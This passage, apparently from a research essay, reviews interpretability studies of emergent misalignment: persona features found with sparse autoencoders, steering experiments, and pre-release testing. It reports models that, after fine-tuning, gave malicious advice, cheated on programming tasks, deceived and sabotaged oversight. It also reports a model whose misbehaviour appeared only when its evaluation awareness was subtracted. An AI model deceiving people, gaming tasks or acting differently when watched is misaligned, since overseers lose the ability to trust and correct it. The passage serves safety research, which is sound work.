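The easiest fix therefore required no knowledge of the feature, and the examples could even be unrelated to alignment. Internal access seems to help most with early warning. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer once in 1,000 responses. If we collect one answer to each of the 44 prompts, there is a 96% chance that none is malicious. But the average activation of a relevant feature could already be higher, because the activation can change on every prompt. Measuring it is a practical shortcut for detecting the rare behaviour that ARC hopes to estimate by calculation.

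The feature's ability to distinguish the models is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose it by comparing misaligned models with the original. A proper test would be to fix the feature and a threshold in advance, then apply them to newly trained models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. Steering single features raised the share of misaligned answers from an aligned model to as much as 62%, and lowered the share from misaligned models almost to normal.

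Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the idea that models learn such characters from ordinary text, before anyone fine-tunes them on bad advice, but it doesn't show that the stories cause emergent misalignment. The direct test would be to train the model again without the stories and see whether emergent misalignment still occurs.

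### What lies between the persona and the weights

According to the persona explanation, a model learning to predict text comes to represent the kinds of characters who write or appear in it. Training the model on bad advice about one subject strengthens its representation of characters who would give such advice, and these characters behave badly on other subjects too. The explanation leaves out whether the advice was about cars or health because that makes little difference to the result.

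This is an explanation in terms of representations and dispositions. The sparse autoencoder came from the programme of building upward from small parts, but here the researchers used it to find a direction and get an idea of what it meant, without working out a circuit. A simpler method, such as subtracting the original model's average activations from the misaligned model's, might also have found a useful direction. In AxBench, such differences between averages beat autoencoder features at both detection and steering. The autoencoder has the advantage that each feature comes with examples of text that activate it, which is how the researchers recognised a character.

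Wang and colleagues measured a change in activations caused by fine-tuning, but the persona account doesn't identify which weight changes strengthen the persona feature, or which components use the feature to produce advice to rob a bank.

The account also doesn't explain why training strengthens a general character when the model could have learned a narrow rule, such as "give bad advice about cars". The reason may be that strengthening an existing representation takes a smaller change to the weights than building a new rule. Researchers could test this by comparing the size of the change each requires and checking whether the difference predicts which models become broadly misaligned.

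These gaps matter because the effect has exceptions. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real programming tasks, deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but the models did not become broadly misaligned. Bad answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The persona explanation doesn't predict these exceptions. A lower-level account might predict them, just as the bonds between a peg's particles explain when the peg will soften.

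### Using internal evidence before a release

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence about behaviour that ordinary tests might miss. When Anthropic subtracted the direction for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed misaligned behaviour that the unmodified tests had missed.

The case doesn't show that researchers needed internal access to find the misbehaviour. They might also have found it by making the tests more realistic, so that the model had less reason to suspect it was being tested. A fair comparison would give one team the activations and another the same amount of time to improve the scenarios, then measure how much real misbehaviour each team uncovered.

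It is also hard to know how much of this misbehaviour would occur in actual use. The false confessions in AuditBench show that steering can produce evidence of faults a model doesn't have. One partial check is to add random directions of the same size and see whether they cause misbehaviour as often. If they cause it less often, general damage to the model probably isn't the explanation.

Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. A negative result is the hardest to interpret when deciding whether to release a model, because the researchers may have subtracted the wrong direction.
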